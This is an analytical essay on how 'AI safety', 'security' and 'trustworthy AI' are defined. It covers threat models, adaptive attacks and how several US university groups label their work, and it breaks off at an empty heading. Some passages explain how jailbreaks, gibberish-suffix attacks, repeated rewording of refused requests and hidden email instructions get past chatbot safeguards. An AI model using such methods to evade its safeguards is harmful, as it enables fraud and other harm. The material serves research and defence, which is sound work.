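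The second community would also reward papers for how they are written. If two groups ran the same experiment on an existing chatbot, and only one added a paragraph on why the result should hold for much more powerful systems, only that group's paper would count as safety research, even though the paragraph may be a guess. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping. They also worry that companies could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation of present harms.

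They recommend that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms publish in the same places, that AI companies stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders of AI safety consider work that does not mention catastrophe.

### Whether a broad field loses its priorities

The most serious objection to a field covering all AI harms is that it would have no priorities. If bias, privacy violations, job losses and extinction all count as safety, the label no longer helps funders choose what to support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophe would lose its automatic priority but would still come first if it were the best way to reduce harm.

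This answer is right in principle, but it assumes that a broad community would judge merit well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defined their first community as one that judges merit well, so it is almost certain to win the comparison. A real committee might have to choose between an audit that would stop a hiring tool from rejecting 2,000 qualified women and a project on whether future models could hide their aims. The audit's benefit can be counted, while the case for the second project rests on an argument about a disaster that may never happen. Committees that prefer measurable results would tend to choose the audit even if the other project were worth more.

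Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that work on catastrophe will not prove to have more merit than other safety work. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably conclude that the broader label would reduce funding for work on catastrophe. Many of their opponents' priorities are based on the size of the possible loss. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that once everyone was extinct the other issues would "cease to even matter".

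Critics of the catastrophic reading make the reverse complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. They argue that attention to unlikely disasters takes talent and money from work on harms that people, often in marginalised groups, are already suffering. A funder's choice between the two depends on its estimates of how likely a catastrophe is and how much a given project would reduce that likelihood, and a definition of AI safety can't provide those estimates.

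In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe how the term "safety" has expanded from its engineering sense, which concerns harm to people, property and the environment, to cover bias, damage to democracy, emotional wellbeing and existential risk. They warn that the concept could lose its practical meaning if everything is treated as a safety issue. The journalist Reed Albergotti made the point by comparison with the US agency for workplace safety, which prevents injuries but does not also handle discrimination or retrain workers who have lost their jobs.

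On this account, extinction was also added to the older meaning of safety, so researchers who study it cannot claim that bias is the only addition. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is good overall. A broader concept can make developers state which harms they considered and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable, but it can also hide trade-offs between safety and other values.

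The case for the Safety Conception is therefore stronger for conferences and public consultations than for grants. A conference can accept papers on both bias and deception with little loss to either. A grant programme has a fixed budget, and its managers may have good reasons to reserve it for a neglected problem. They could do this under a more precise name, such as "existential safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably still object, since they oppose a separate discipline for existential risks whatever it is called.

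### Who is heard

How a field is defined also affects who advises governments and companies. If officials think AI safety means preventing extinction, they will invite people who study advanced AI. A specialist in discrimination may know more about a system already used to decide who gets a loan, but the officials will not regard her as a safety expert.

Silva and Oduro see this effect in the policies that leading AI companies publish on severe risks. The policies mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set levels of ability at which a company must add safeguards. Most set no such level for racial discrimination. Nvidia's policy is an exception because it includes a category for unlawful discrimination at scale, which leads to a review by an ethics committee.

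The research shows a similar separation. None of the 2,182 safety papers in the study named Black communities in its abstract. Silva and Oduro had assigned most work on social bias to ethics in advance, so some of this gap comes from their definition. They therefore also checked all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever field they had assigned them to, and found that only three described racial harm in terms of safety. Several of the others dealt with safety measures that went wrong, such as filters for toxic language that disadvantaged speakers of African American English. A safety team that read only safety papers could miss evidence that its filter harms people.

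Governments have not always limited "safety" to preventing catastrophe. The discussion paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the same year as the extinction statement, covered societal harms such as bias and disruption to jobs, as well as misuse and loss of control. John Tasioulas, who directed the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun".

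### Money, urgency and effective altruism

A foundation that works on catastrophic risks will take the label as a sign that a group shares its concern. Its grants can be large by the standards of university research. In 2025 Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months on its call for technical AI safety research, twice the planned budget of the NSF programme it had helped to fund.

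The label also suggests urgency, because the argument about capability implies that researchers must develop oversight before the most capable systems arrive. A foundation may accept a less certain result for that reason, but it will still want to know how the project would reduce the risk. A group that measures robustness on photographs therefore needs to explain why its findings would apply to more advanced systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard the paragraph that makes this case as gatekeeping, but it may win the group the grant. Public agencies may be less receptive, judging by the new name of NIST's consortium.

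Sceptical peers may take the label as a sign of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. Some members are longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. They have a particular reason to care about extinction because it would prevent those lives. Roytburg and Miller describe the movement as a heavy influence on the field, and Fearnley and Habli report that the connection worries researchers who work on safe and responsible AI but do not want to join such a movement.

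Silva and Oduro make a harsher criticism. They draw on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the ideas behind much of AI safety to a group of overlapping ideologies, including effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those ideologies to eugenics. A reviewer who accepts this history may distrust a safety paper before reading its results. But whether an interpretability method works does not depend on its inventor's beliefs about the distant future, and many of the people who signed the 2023 statement had no known connection with the movement. The criticism applies more directly to funding, because a foundation's moral views affect which projects it pays for.

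A group can reduce the suspicion by naming the harm it studies and saying how large that harm must be to count. A sceptical colleague learns more from "We test whether models help novices to make biological weapons" than from "we work on AI safety", and the first description doesn't require a view on longtermism.

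## Security as defence against an adversary

Computer security researchers start with an attacker, whereas researchers studying catastrophic risk start with a harm and ask what might cause it. The attacker may be imaginary, but security researchers have to describe the attacker precisely enough for others to check whether a system would withstand the attack.

### The three parts of a threat model

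*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains how to write a threat model for defences against adversarial inputs. It divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The standard example of a system to defend is a model that names the object in a photograph.

An attacker may want a system to give any wrong answer or one in particular. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, usually wants it to pass a malicious file as harmless and gains nothing if it blocks a harmless one.

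The capability is a limit on what the attacker can change. In the standard example, the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small fixed amount, often 8/255. Software usually stores a pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change few people would notice. Without a limit the test would mean little, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, and "dog" would be the correct answer.

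With a limit, researchers can define robustness as a number:

worst-case loss = average over photographs of [ largest *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) for any *x′* within *ε* of *x* ]

Here *x* is a photograph, *y* the right answer, *f* the model and *ε* the limit on how much each pixel can change. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For each photograph, the attacker picks the altered version *x′* with the highest loss. Ordinary accuracy tests use *x* itself, and a researcher can estimate the average from a few hundred photographs. The worst case is much harder to find. Even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with up to 17 permitted settings, so the number of altered versions has nearly 3,800 digits. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run the best attacks they have.

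An attacker may know everything about a model or almost nothing. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its internal numbers. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the answers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "grey-box" level between them and a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access to the model. It describes the white-box case as the most common in tests of robustness, because it permits the strongest attacks.

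The assumption that an attacker knows how a defence works comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should remain safe when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to AI, allowing a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A developer who adds the same secret number to every answer fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows the correct answer can subtract it from the system's answer to find the number.

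A threat model also makes it possible to disprove a security claim. Without one, "Our model is secure" is either untestable or false, since someone could always break into the building and alter the computer. A rival laboratory can disprove a claim such as "Our model names 60 per cent of these photographs correctly when a white-box attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255", provided its attack keeps to the same limit. An attack that changes pixels by 40/255 may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not disprove the claim.

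For the same reason, readers cannot rank two systems by their attack success rates alone. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing such rates across threat models or goals. One attacker might hide a trigger in a robot's training data so that it makes a chosen movement on cue, while another might put a printed patch in front of its camera to make it clumsy. A 30 per cent success rate for the first attack could be worse than 80 per cent for the second.

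The pixel limit is a poor model of real attackers, who can turn a picture sideways or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede this, and they also doubt that many people have a financial motive to confuse self-driving cars. They defend the limit because a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom. The test is therefore useful for finding weak models, but a model that passes may still be weak in practice.

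### Tests that ignore the defence

Security reviewers ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the particular defence. Suppose a group adds a filter to its image model to catch altered photographs, and the filter stops five well-known attacks. A reviewer will probably reject the group's paper, because the inventors of those attacks did not know about the filter, while a real attacker may know about it and look for alterations it misses.

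Old attacks can fail against a weak defence because most attacks on image models use the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each pixel. Some defences distort the gradient, for example by rounding numbers inside the model so that small changes seem to have no effect. The attack then can't tell which way to change the image, but images that cause errors still exist. An attacker who understands the defence can often recover a usable direction, either by sending many inputs and observing the outputs or by measuring the error differently.

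*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven defences. It recommended that any convincing threat model at least assume that the attacker knows the model's design and training method and can query the model. A year later, Carlini and colleagues wrote that other researchers quickly showed most proposed defences to be incorrect, and that tests with non-adaptive attacks, which are not tailored to the defence, had very limited value. An earlier paper by Carlini and another researcher had included an attacker who knew nothing of the defence, but only to show that some defences failed even then. The two now regretted not making this purpose explicit and discouraged others from citing the paper to support non-adaptive tests.

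The strictness is needed because inventors can show that a defence works only by showing that no permitted attack gets through, and a finite number of failed attacks cannot show that. Failed attacks are still evidence, but how much depends on how hard the testers tried. The people who built the defence have the least reason to try hard, so Carlini and colleagues urge them to do their best to break it.

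A defence that fails against attackers can still be useful for safety. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich in which a defence that attackers had bypassed still made a model considerably better at handling common image faults. A hospital with blurry scans might want that defence even though it doesn't stop attackers.

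### One fault in 10,000 uses

A short calculation separates chance from intent. Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 random uses, so the chance *p* of hitting it in one use is 0.0001. As in the calculation for clean test records, the chance of missing it *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An attacker who tries *n* times therefore finds the fault at least once with probability

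1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each try independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who makes 10,000 tries has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000). With 30,000 tries the chance is about 95 per cent. At one try per second, a computer would need just under three hours for 10,000 tries and a little over eight for 30,000. This is the safety engineers' rule of 3/*n* used in reverse, because the attacker is looking for a failure that the tester hopes not to find.

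There is also a 63 per cent chance that at least one of ten thousand ordinary users would hit the fault. Ordinary users would keep hitting it at the old rate, about 100 times in a million uses, but an attacker who has found an input that works can send it again or publish it, and the failure rate for that input may then be close to 100 per cent. Qi and colleagues give the example of a fault that occurs by accident once in a million times but that an attacker can trigger every time. They add that past records predict attacks badly because attackers change their methods.

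The formula assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Real attackers can do better by learning from near misses. They can do worse if they repeat an input, because an image model normally gives the same answer to the same photograph, so sending one photograph 10,000 times amounts to a single try. They can also do worse if the faults cluster in one kind of input that they never think of, or if a company closes their account after 50 suspicious requests. The 63 per cent is therefore a reference point for repeated independent tries, and a group that tests a real system should report how many tries its own attack needed.

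Papers differ on whether it matters that an attack takes longer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats two defences as equally robust if finding a damaging input takes one second against the first and ten against the second. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* counts computing effort as part of the attacker's capability. Ten seconds would not deter anyone attacking a model on their own computer. But if the model runs on the servers of a company that limits requests, cutting *p* to a tenth multiplies the attacker's expected waiting time by ten, which could turn a week into more than two months.

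The same formula shows why safety engineers might want attackers to test their systems. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it much sooner. If a capable attacker finds nothing, accidents of that kind are probably rare.

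### Why language models made "secure" harder to define

In 2025 Rando, Zhang, Carlini and the head of the Zurich laboratory, Tramèr, argued in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that these habits had become much harder to keep. They note that even the narrow problem of defending against pixel changes remained largely unsolved after a decade, although researchers agreed on what counted as success. With language models, researchers no longer agree on what counts as success.

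An attacker's goal is harder to define for a chatbot than for an image classifier. A photograph of a cat has a right label, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. It is unclear, for example, whether a vague and useless description of a bomb counts as harmful, and non-experts often cannot tell whether instructions would work. The attacker's capabilities are also hard to limit. Researchers can restrict attacks on image classifiers to small changes, which leave the right label unchanged. But a chatbot should refuse to help a poisoner however long or strange the request is, so researchers allow any text at all. This includes cases that hardly seem to be attacks, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has typed in. Some threat models even allow attackers to retrain the model, because an attacker who needs only the dangerous answer does not care if the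 model becomes bad at everything else.

Attacks on language models are also harder to search for, because a computer can adjust a pixel in tiny steps by following the gradient but cannot change a word slightly in the same way. Automated attacks beat human ones on image models, but Rando and colleagues reported that people still found worse failures than programs did on language models. Laboratories can repeat automated attacks more easily than human ones, but a defence that survives the automated attacks may not have been tested against a strong attacker.

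When testing attacks and defences, researchers commonly use a second language model to judge whether each answer is harmful, because people cannot read thousands of them. Many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, so that a success is counted as a failure. A developer could even build the judge into the defence and block every answer it marks as harmful, which would give the defence a perfect score by definition. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly secure, so testers have to measure how useful the model remains. No single test measures usefulness for a system that people use for almost anything.

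Companies run many leading models on their own servers and change the models without notice. A laboratory that repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system, with new filters around it.

Terms used in privacy research have become unclear in the same way. One established attack tests whether a given image or document was in a model's training data. For a small image model, researchers can train a second copy without the image and compare the two. For a language model, a second copy may cost millions of dollars, and the comparison is hard to interpret. A model may be able to summarise the plot of *Harry Potter* after training on encyclopaedia articles and fan discussions, without the novels.

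Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. One is that researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones, which are messier. Another is that refusing is simpler than classifying, because an image model must label guacamole correctly and never give a cat the same label, while a chatbot only has to avoid ever explaining how to make explosives. They reply that a person can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts, which makes it hard even to define what the chatbot must never do. They accept that newer models are harder to attack, but think this is mostly progress on average cases. Most models still produced harmful answers under a determined attack.

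They propose that each paper choose between two aims. A paper that exposes a danger in a product people use can define harm loosely, provided the harm is clear and immediate. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should choose a narrow problem with exact rules, as the pixel researchers did. The advice seems sound, but as the image researchers already know, we may learn little about real attackers from success under narrow rules. Some attacks on language models come closer to being both realistic and easy to test precisely. For example, when someone hides instructions in an email to make an AI assistant forward private messages, a tester can check whether the assistant sent them.

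The position had not changed much by July 2026. In a working draft from that month, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) calls the safeguards on hosted models modestly effective and describes a continuing arms race. He writes that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely, and that current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage.

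### Separating security from safety by intent or by object

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff of Ohio State University distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes" to people, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, preserving its confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

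A message from Alice to Bob illustrates the difference between protecting against accidents and protecting against an adversary. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs, he knows that something went wrong. The checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who wants to change the message, because she can calculate a new checksum for her version. Alice therefore needs a message authentication code, which she calculates with a key that only she and Bob have. Without the key, Eve cannot calculate a valid code for her version, even if she knows the method.

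A medical model that misreads an X-ray because of a smudge has a safety problem, and one that misreads it because someone planted false examples in its training data has a security problem. Lin's slides for a talk on *AI Safety vs. AI Security* make the same comparison with two road incidents. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its detection failed, with emergency braking disabled and a distracted safety driver at the wheel. In 2015 hackers took remote control of a Jeep's steering and brakes, which led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. The slides also arrange causes along a scale from pure accident to pure attack, with negligence in the middle. This is more realistic than a sharp line, since hackers often get in because somebody neglected maintenance.

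A year earlier, Qi and colleagues distinguished safety, which protects the outside world from the system, from security, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. They traced how this difference has shaped the two fields' assumptions, methods and rules. Safety researchers usually reduce an average loss over expected conditions, while security researchers treat the problem as a game against an opponent who picks the worst case. Qi and colleagues wanted people who manage AI risk to include both safety and security by name, however those people define the terms.

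The practical reason for distinguishing safety from security is that using one word for both can lead people to neglect one of them. US rules already required medical device makers to manage risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue separate cybersecurity guidance in 2014, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022. Chinese uses *anquan* for both safety and security, and Russian uses *bezopasnost*, so an international agreement on "AI safety" could mean different things to its signatories.

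According to both papers, safety and security depend on each other and sometimes conflict. An attacker who takes over a car breaches its security, and any crash that results is a safety failure. Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack but often less accurate on ordinary inputs, so a clinic that nobody attacks might be safer with a model trained without it.

### A paying customer who misuses a chatbot

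Misuse is the hardest case for any line between safety and security. Suppose a man with a chatbot subscription wants messages that will trick pensioners out of their savings. The chatbot might write them as soon as he asks, or it might refuse at first and write them only after he has repeatedly reworded the request.

For Lin, Sun and Shroff, the second version is a matter of security, since he deliberately got past a safeguard. The first is less clear, because he intends harm but has used the product he paid for and has not attacked the system's data, algorithms or operations. Their summary of chatbot risks puts avoiding inherently harmful instructions under safety and preventing intentional misuse under security.

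Qi and colleagues define safety in terms of harm to people outside the system, so the first version is a safety failure. In the second, the attacker has broken the integrity of the safeguard, which is a security failure that leads to a safety failure. They treat malicious use as needing both safety and security experts, because alignment training teaches a model to refuse and security research tests whether it still refuses under attack.

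Rescorla treats misuse by malicious customers as a security problem, because he reserves safety for cases in which nobody is malicious. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Lin, Sun and Shroff cite, instead defines safety to include keeping a system from "being used for nefarious purposes", and limits security to resilience against technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's code.

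| Basis of the line | He asks and the chatbot complies | He rewords the request until it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to attack the system | Unclear | Security |
| What needs protecting | Safety | Security, then safety |
| Malice of anyone involved | Security | Security |
| Harmful use or technical interference | Safety | Safety |

The definitions that depend on intent are also weak because a company usually sees only the text. Someone who trains bank staff to spot fraud could send the same request as a fraudster. Rescorla calls the line blurry because chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests, so honest users learn to push back, some without knowing that the limit is deliberate. Qi and colleagues also mention people who provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun.

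The answer may affect who pays for the harm. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US court could hold a company liable if it had no safeguards and its model caused harm, but that a user who defeats good safeguards might break the causal link to the company. They stress that the law is unsettled. Still, the company would have some reason to call the fraud an attack by a customer, and the pensioners would have some reason to blame an unsafe product.

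A threat model is more useful here than either label. The customer wants a set of convincing messages and knows nothing about the model's internals. He can write whatever he likes, but his subscription limits him to, say, 200 requests a day. If one reworded request in 10,000 succeeds and the tries are independent, he needs 50 days for a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. With 100 accounts, he needs half a day. Limits on accounts therefore matter as much as the model's refusals, whichever department is responsible for them.

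The threat model does not establish how much harm a successful attack would cause. Critics of research on bypassing safeguards often say that the bomb instructions in such papers are too naive to work. Qi and colleagues answer that the safeguard is itself the asset, and that practice in defending it will matter more as models become capable of greater harm. This justifies the research, but not every conclusion people draw from it. A success rate of 90 in 100 attempts measures how often the safeguard fails, but does not show that the answers would let anyone do more damage than they could with a library book.

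### What a security group promises

When a system is called "secure", readers will expect a written threat model, an attacker assumed to know the defence, and enough detail for others to try to break the result. Past defences have been broken, which is a reason not to take the label on trust, but it is to the field's credit that security researchers found most of the failures by attacking one another's work.

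The word "secure" also implies a claim about the worst case, which outsiders can easily misread. A press release may shorten "secure against an attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8/255" to "secure", so a good group repeats the condition. Programme officers may also want to know how likely the attack is. Many threat models leave that out because the worst case does not depend on how many people would attempt the attack.

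Researchers in cryptography and network security will recognise the terms keys, assets and adversaries, and can judge a paper by standards they already use. Security work on image models resembles their own more closely than work on chatbots does. Rando and colleagues complain that no current defence for language models allows a formal analysis of its strength, which a cryptographer would normally expect.

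The "security" label can bring in funders that a safety group might not approach. While NSF's programme on safe learning-enabled systems excluded work on adversaries, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) was paying for it under Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Qi and colleagues thank that DARPA programme, Amazon, eBay and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency, among their funders. Military money can lead readers to think that a group works on national security when it studies how an image model behaves.

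A security group can also lose funding because of the adjective it uses to describe its work. One of Lin's slides, under a heading about the cost of confusion, includes an unsourced quotation that proposals on "Secure Learning-Enabled Systems" were all declined. This is thin evidence, but it is consistent with NSF's published exclusion. Lin, Sun and Shroff acknowledge support from a Schmidt Sciences "Safety Science" award in a paper that aims to keep the terms "safety" and "security" distinct.

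## How four US university groups describe themselves

In early 2025 two US universities announced awards to professors known for attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign said Bo Li had joined an AI safety programme, and Carnegie Mellon University said the same about Zico Kolter. Two years earlier, Illinois had called Li's work trustworthy AI, and Kolter had often called his own robust machine learning.

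A group may adopt a new label because its research changed, because its audience changed, or because the word's meaning broadened. If its research changed, its newer papers should address different questions. If its audience changed, it should use several labels at once and choose among them according to the reader. If the word's meaning broadened, people should begin to call even old work "safety", though neither the work nor its readers have changed. Two centres with "safety" in their names, at Stanford University and the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), are useful to compare because a constant name makes other changes easier to see.

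### The Stanford Center for AI Safety

The Stanford Center for AI Safety consisted of four professors and their research groups when it issued an early, undated leaflet for companies. Clark Barrett and David Dill worked on formal verification, Mykel Kochenderfer on decisions under uncertainty, and Dorsa Sadigh on autonomous systems that interact safely with people. Their mission was to develop rigorous techniques for building "safe and trustworthy AI systems" and to establish confidence in their behaviour, so that society would adopt them. Neither this leaflet nor the centre's later brochures give a founding date.

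The Stanford Center for AI Safety now has a broader mission. In its *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective industry partners, it promises research, education and policy work to ensure that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and beneficial for humanity". A research group could fulfil the old mission by publishing a good technique, but no university centre can ensure that AI systems in general are safe. The brochure also mentions "alignment with human values", which the early leaflet did not. The centre has kept one paragraph of the leaflet word for word, about AI components in manufacturing, transport, aerospace and healthcare, and about how hard it is for people to reason about machine-learned systems.

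The Stanford Center for AI Safety's staff changed before its description of its work did. A later leaflet listed 15 professors, including Steve Luby, an epidemiologist who also works on existential risks, but kept the old mission and the same three topics: formal techniques, learning and control, and transparency. The 2026 brochure for companies has five research areas, including the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The centre's home page also lists five areas, but they are the three old topics plus governance and human-AI interaction, without foundation models.

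The centre's sponsors come from both traditions of safety research. Ford, Siemens and Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, make machines that can injure people, while Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute are concerned about advanced AI. Accenture, DARPA and NSF also support the centre. Companies can join for $50,000 to $300,000 a year, and the centre tells them that their association with it will signal their "commitment to responsible AI" to regulators, customers and the public. This pitch could reinforce existing suspicions of ethics-washing.

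Two pieces of the centre's work show how much its name now covers. The first is Reluplex, an algorithm for proving statements about small neural networks, which Barrett, Dill and Kochenderfer developed with two colleagues in 2017 and which won a prize for computer-aided verification in 2024. Each unit in these networks passes on a positive number but turns a negative one into zero, so a network with 300 units can have up to 2^300 combinations of the two cases. Reluplex puts off deciding which case applies to each unit, and can often settle a question after examining the cases for only a few units. The researchers used it to check networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, for example to prove that a network would never give certain advice when another aircraft was in a given position. This is safety engineering, although the proof covers only the network and not the sensors that supply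 its data.

The second is a set of mental health safety benchmarks for language models, which the psychiatrist Nina Vasan created with MLCommons, an industry consortium. The centre calls them the first of their kind. They concern harm to people, but not from an aircraft or other machine whose dangerous states an engineer could list. Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety, which fits these benchmarks better than either of the older senses does.

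At Stanford, then, the research changed, mainly because the centre recruited people from other fields. The meaning of "safety" also broadened. The brochure's "AI Safety Connection" column has an entry for every affiliated professor, and Charles Eesley's is his research on how algorithms influence digital platforms and misinformation. The documents don't show whether the centre led these professors to new questions or relabelled work they were already doing.

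### Penn's ASSET Center

Penn's engineering school founded the ASSET Center in the summer of 2022 under the computer scientist Rajeev Alur. The name stands for "AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy", and the centre's founding statement, *About ASSET*, explains each adjective. A safe system makes correct decisions, such as stopping a car at a red light, responds sensibly when it lacks information, and recognises its own mistakes. An explainable system lets programmers see how the input led to the decision.

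Alur said that trustworthiness depends on who has to trust the system. A patient whose device delivers drugs automatically may care most about safety, while a doctor who receives an automated diagnosis may care most about the reasons for it. NIST also makes safety and explainability parts of trustworthiness, but Alur's version is useful to a centre with many partners, which can emphasise a different adjective for each without changing its mission.

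The ASSET Center's mission has hardly changed. It still aims to develop science and tools so that designers can guarantee that a system does what they designed it to do, and users can trust it to do what they expect. But in an article from late 2023, the center introduced its work by referring to President Biden's executive order on AI safety and security, and much of the research it described was about ChatGPT, which did not exist when the center opened. Alur admitted that he and his colleagues had not expected the AI boom.

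One project in that article was SmoothLLM, a defence by Eric Wong and his colleagues against jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a chatbot's safeguards. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a request, inserts small random typos into each, and goes by the majority of the answers. It was designed for attacks that add a string of what looks like gibberish to a dangerous question, and the string usually stops working if a few characters change. If each character has a 1 in 10 chance of being changed, a string of 100 characters has a chance of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, of surviving unchanged in any one copy, while a person can still read the question. Wong's team reported that the success rate of certain jailbreaks fell from 80% to less than 1%. The paper belongs to adversarial security, and a reviewer in that field would ask how well the defence works against someone who knows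 about the typos and persuades the chatbot in plain English instead.

Surbhi Goel studies how transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn shortcuts. For example, one way to tell whether a lamp that starts off is on after many switch flips is to follow each flip in order. A shortcut is to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. Shortcuts are faster and work well in training, but Goel says they leave room for errors in real use. These errors don't involve an attacker, so her work fits validity and reliability, the first item on NIST's list of trustworthy properties.

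The centre's funders and partners emphasise different adjectives. The Computational Social Listening Lab's *Penn Engineering PhD Students Receive Amazon Funding to Advance Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports that Amazon's cloud business gave $700,000 for ten doctoral students to work on "safe and trustworthy AI". It lists fairness, explainability, privacy and human-AI interaction as topics, but not safety. In the same year Alur won a four-year, $7 million award from a federal health research agency. Healthcare Innovation reported the award under the headline *Penn Researchers Seek to Develop More Accurate, Transparent AI Systems* (2024), which uses neither "safe" nor "trustworthy". When Penn joined an industry alliance that February, Alur spoke of "bridging the trust gap" between developers and sceptical users. Schmidt Sciences later spoke of "beneficial" AI when it gave Wong a fellowship.

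The audience explanation therefore fits Penn best. Its research also changed when Wong and Goel turned to language models, but the centre did not need a new label for that. The meaning of "safe" may also have widened, from cars that stop at red lights to chatbots that refuse dangerous requests. The founding statement is too general to settle this, because it mentions medical chatbots in its opening lines but uses a car as its example when defining safety.

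### Bo Li's group at Illinois

Li joined the Illinois faculty in 2018, according to *Bo Li*, a profile from the University of Chicago, where she has also held a post. Her group is called the Secure Learning Lab, but she describes her field as "trustworthy machine learning". The group's long-term goal is to make machine-learning systems "robust, private, and generalizable with guarantees". It has received awards from NSF, Amazon, Google, Facebook and Intel, and $1 million from DARPA for work on defences against deception.

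DecodingTrust, a 2023 paper that won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, fits the label "trustworthy" almost exactly. Li and her colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxic language, stereotypes, privacy, fairness and several kinds of robustness. GPT-4 usually did better on standard tests but was easier to mislead with prompts designed to get round its safeguards, perhaps because it followed instructions more precisely. The eight aspects overlap heavily with NIST's list, and the evidence consists of benchmark scores.

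Another 2023 paper, which the group presented at a security conference, is about the security of federated learning. In federated learning, ten hospitals, for example, could train one model together without showing each other their records. An attacker who controls one hospital's computer could send in misleading updates. To protect privacy, the hospitals can limit each one's influence on the model and add random noise. That limit also restricts the attacker, and the paper uses it to calculate how much damage a given number of malicious participants could do. Within its assumptions, such a bound is stronger evidence of security than a failed attack.

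Illinois described this line of research as "Trustworthy AI" in June 2023. *Taking the Time to Implement Trust in AI* (Seidlitz, 2023) reports on the DARPA project, in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends. Li told Seidlitz that nobody could call a system trustworthy against every possible attack, so researchers had to state the threat model precisely. She was applying a security researcher's standard to the word "trustworthy".

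In March 2025 the same university department announced Li's new award as AI safety work. *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety* (Adams, 2025) described the project as a virtual environment in which red-teaming algorithms automatically test AI systems and agents. Li also planned to study how much model access testers need for different levels of evaluation, which is close to the old distinction between white-box and black-box attackers. The systems were newer than those in the DARPA project, but the method was still to attack them under stated conditions.

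Schmidt Sciences' page on the award, *Bo Li*, originally placed the project under "AI Safety Science". The foundation has since moved it to "Science of Trustworthy AI", with the same description of the work. If Illinois had announced the award after the change, its headline would probably have used "trustworthy", the word Li uses herself.

In business, Li used the label "security". She was chief executive of Virtue AI (2026), which sells what it calls AI security platforms. Meta hired the company's team in June 2026 and parted with them about four months later. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* used "safety" in its headline and "security startup" in its first sentence.

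All this is good evidence that the group's audience changed. The evidence that the group began using "safety" more broadly is weaker. Mintong Kang, one of Li's doctoral students, says he develops "safety and security methods", and in the abstract of a talk on AI agents, *Guarding the Age of Agents*, Li calls for both "trustworthy" agents and "safety-aligned" systems. But the group's contact with safety funders dates back to at least 2021, when one of her students received an Open Philanthropy fellowship. It is unclear from the public descriptions whether Li had long thought of her work as safety or only came to use the word when others did.

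### Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon

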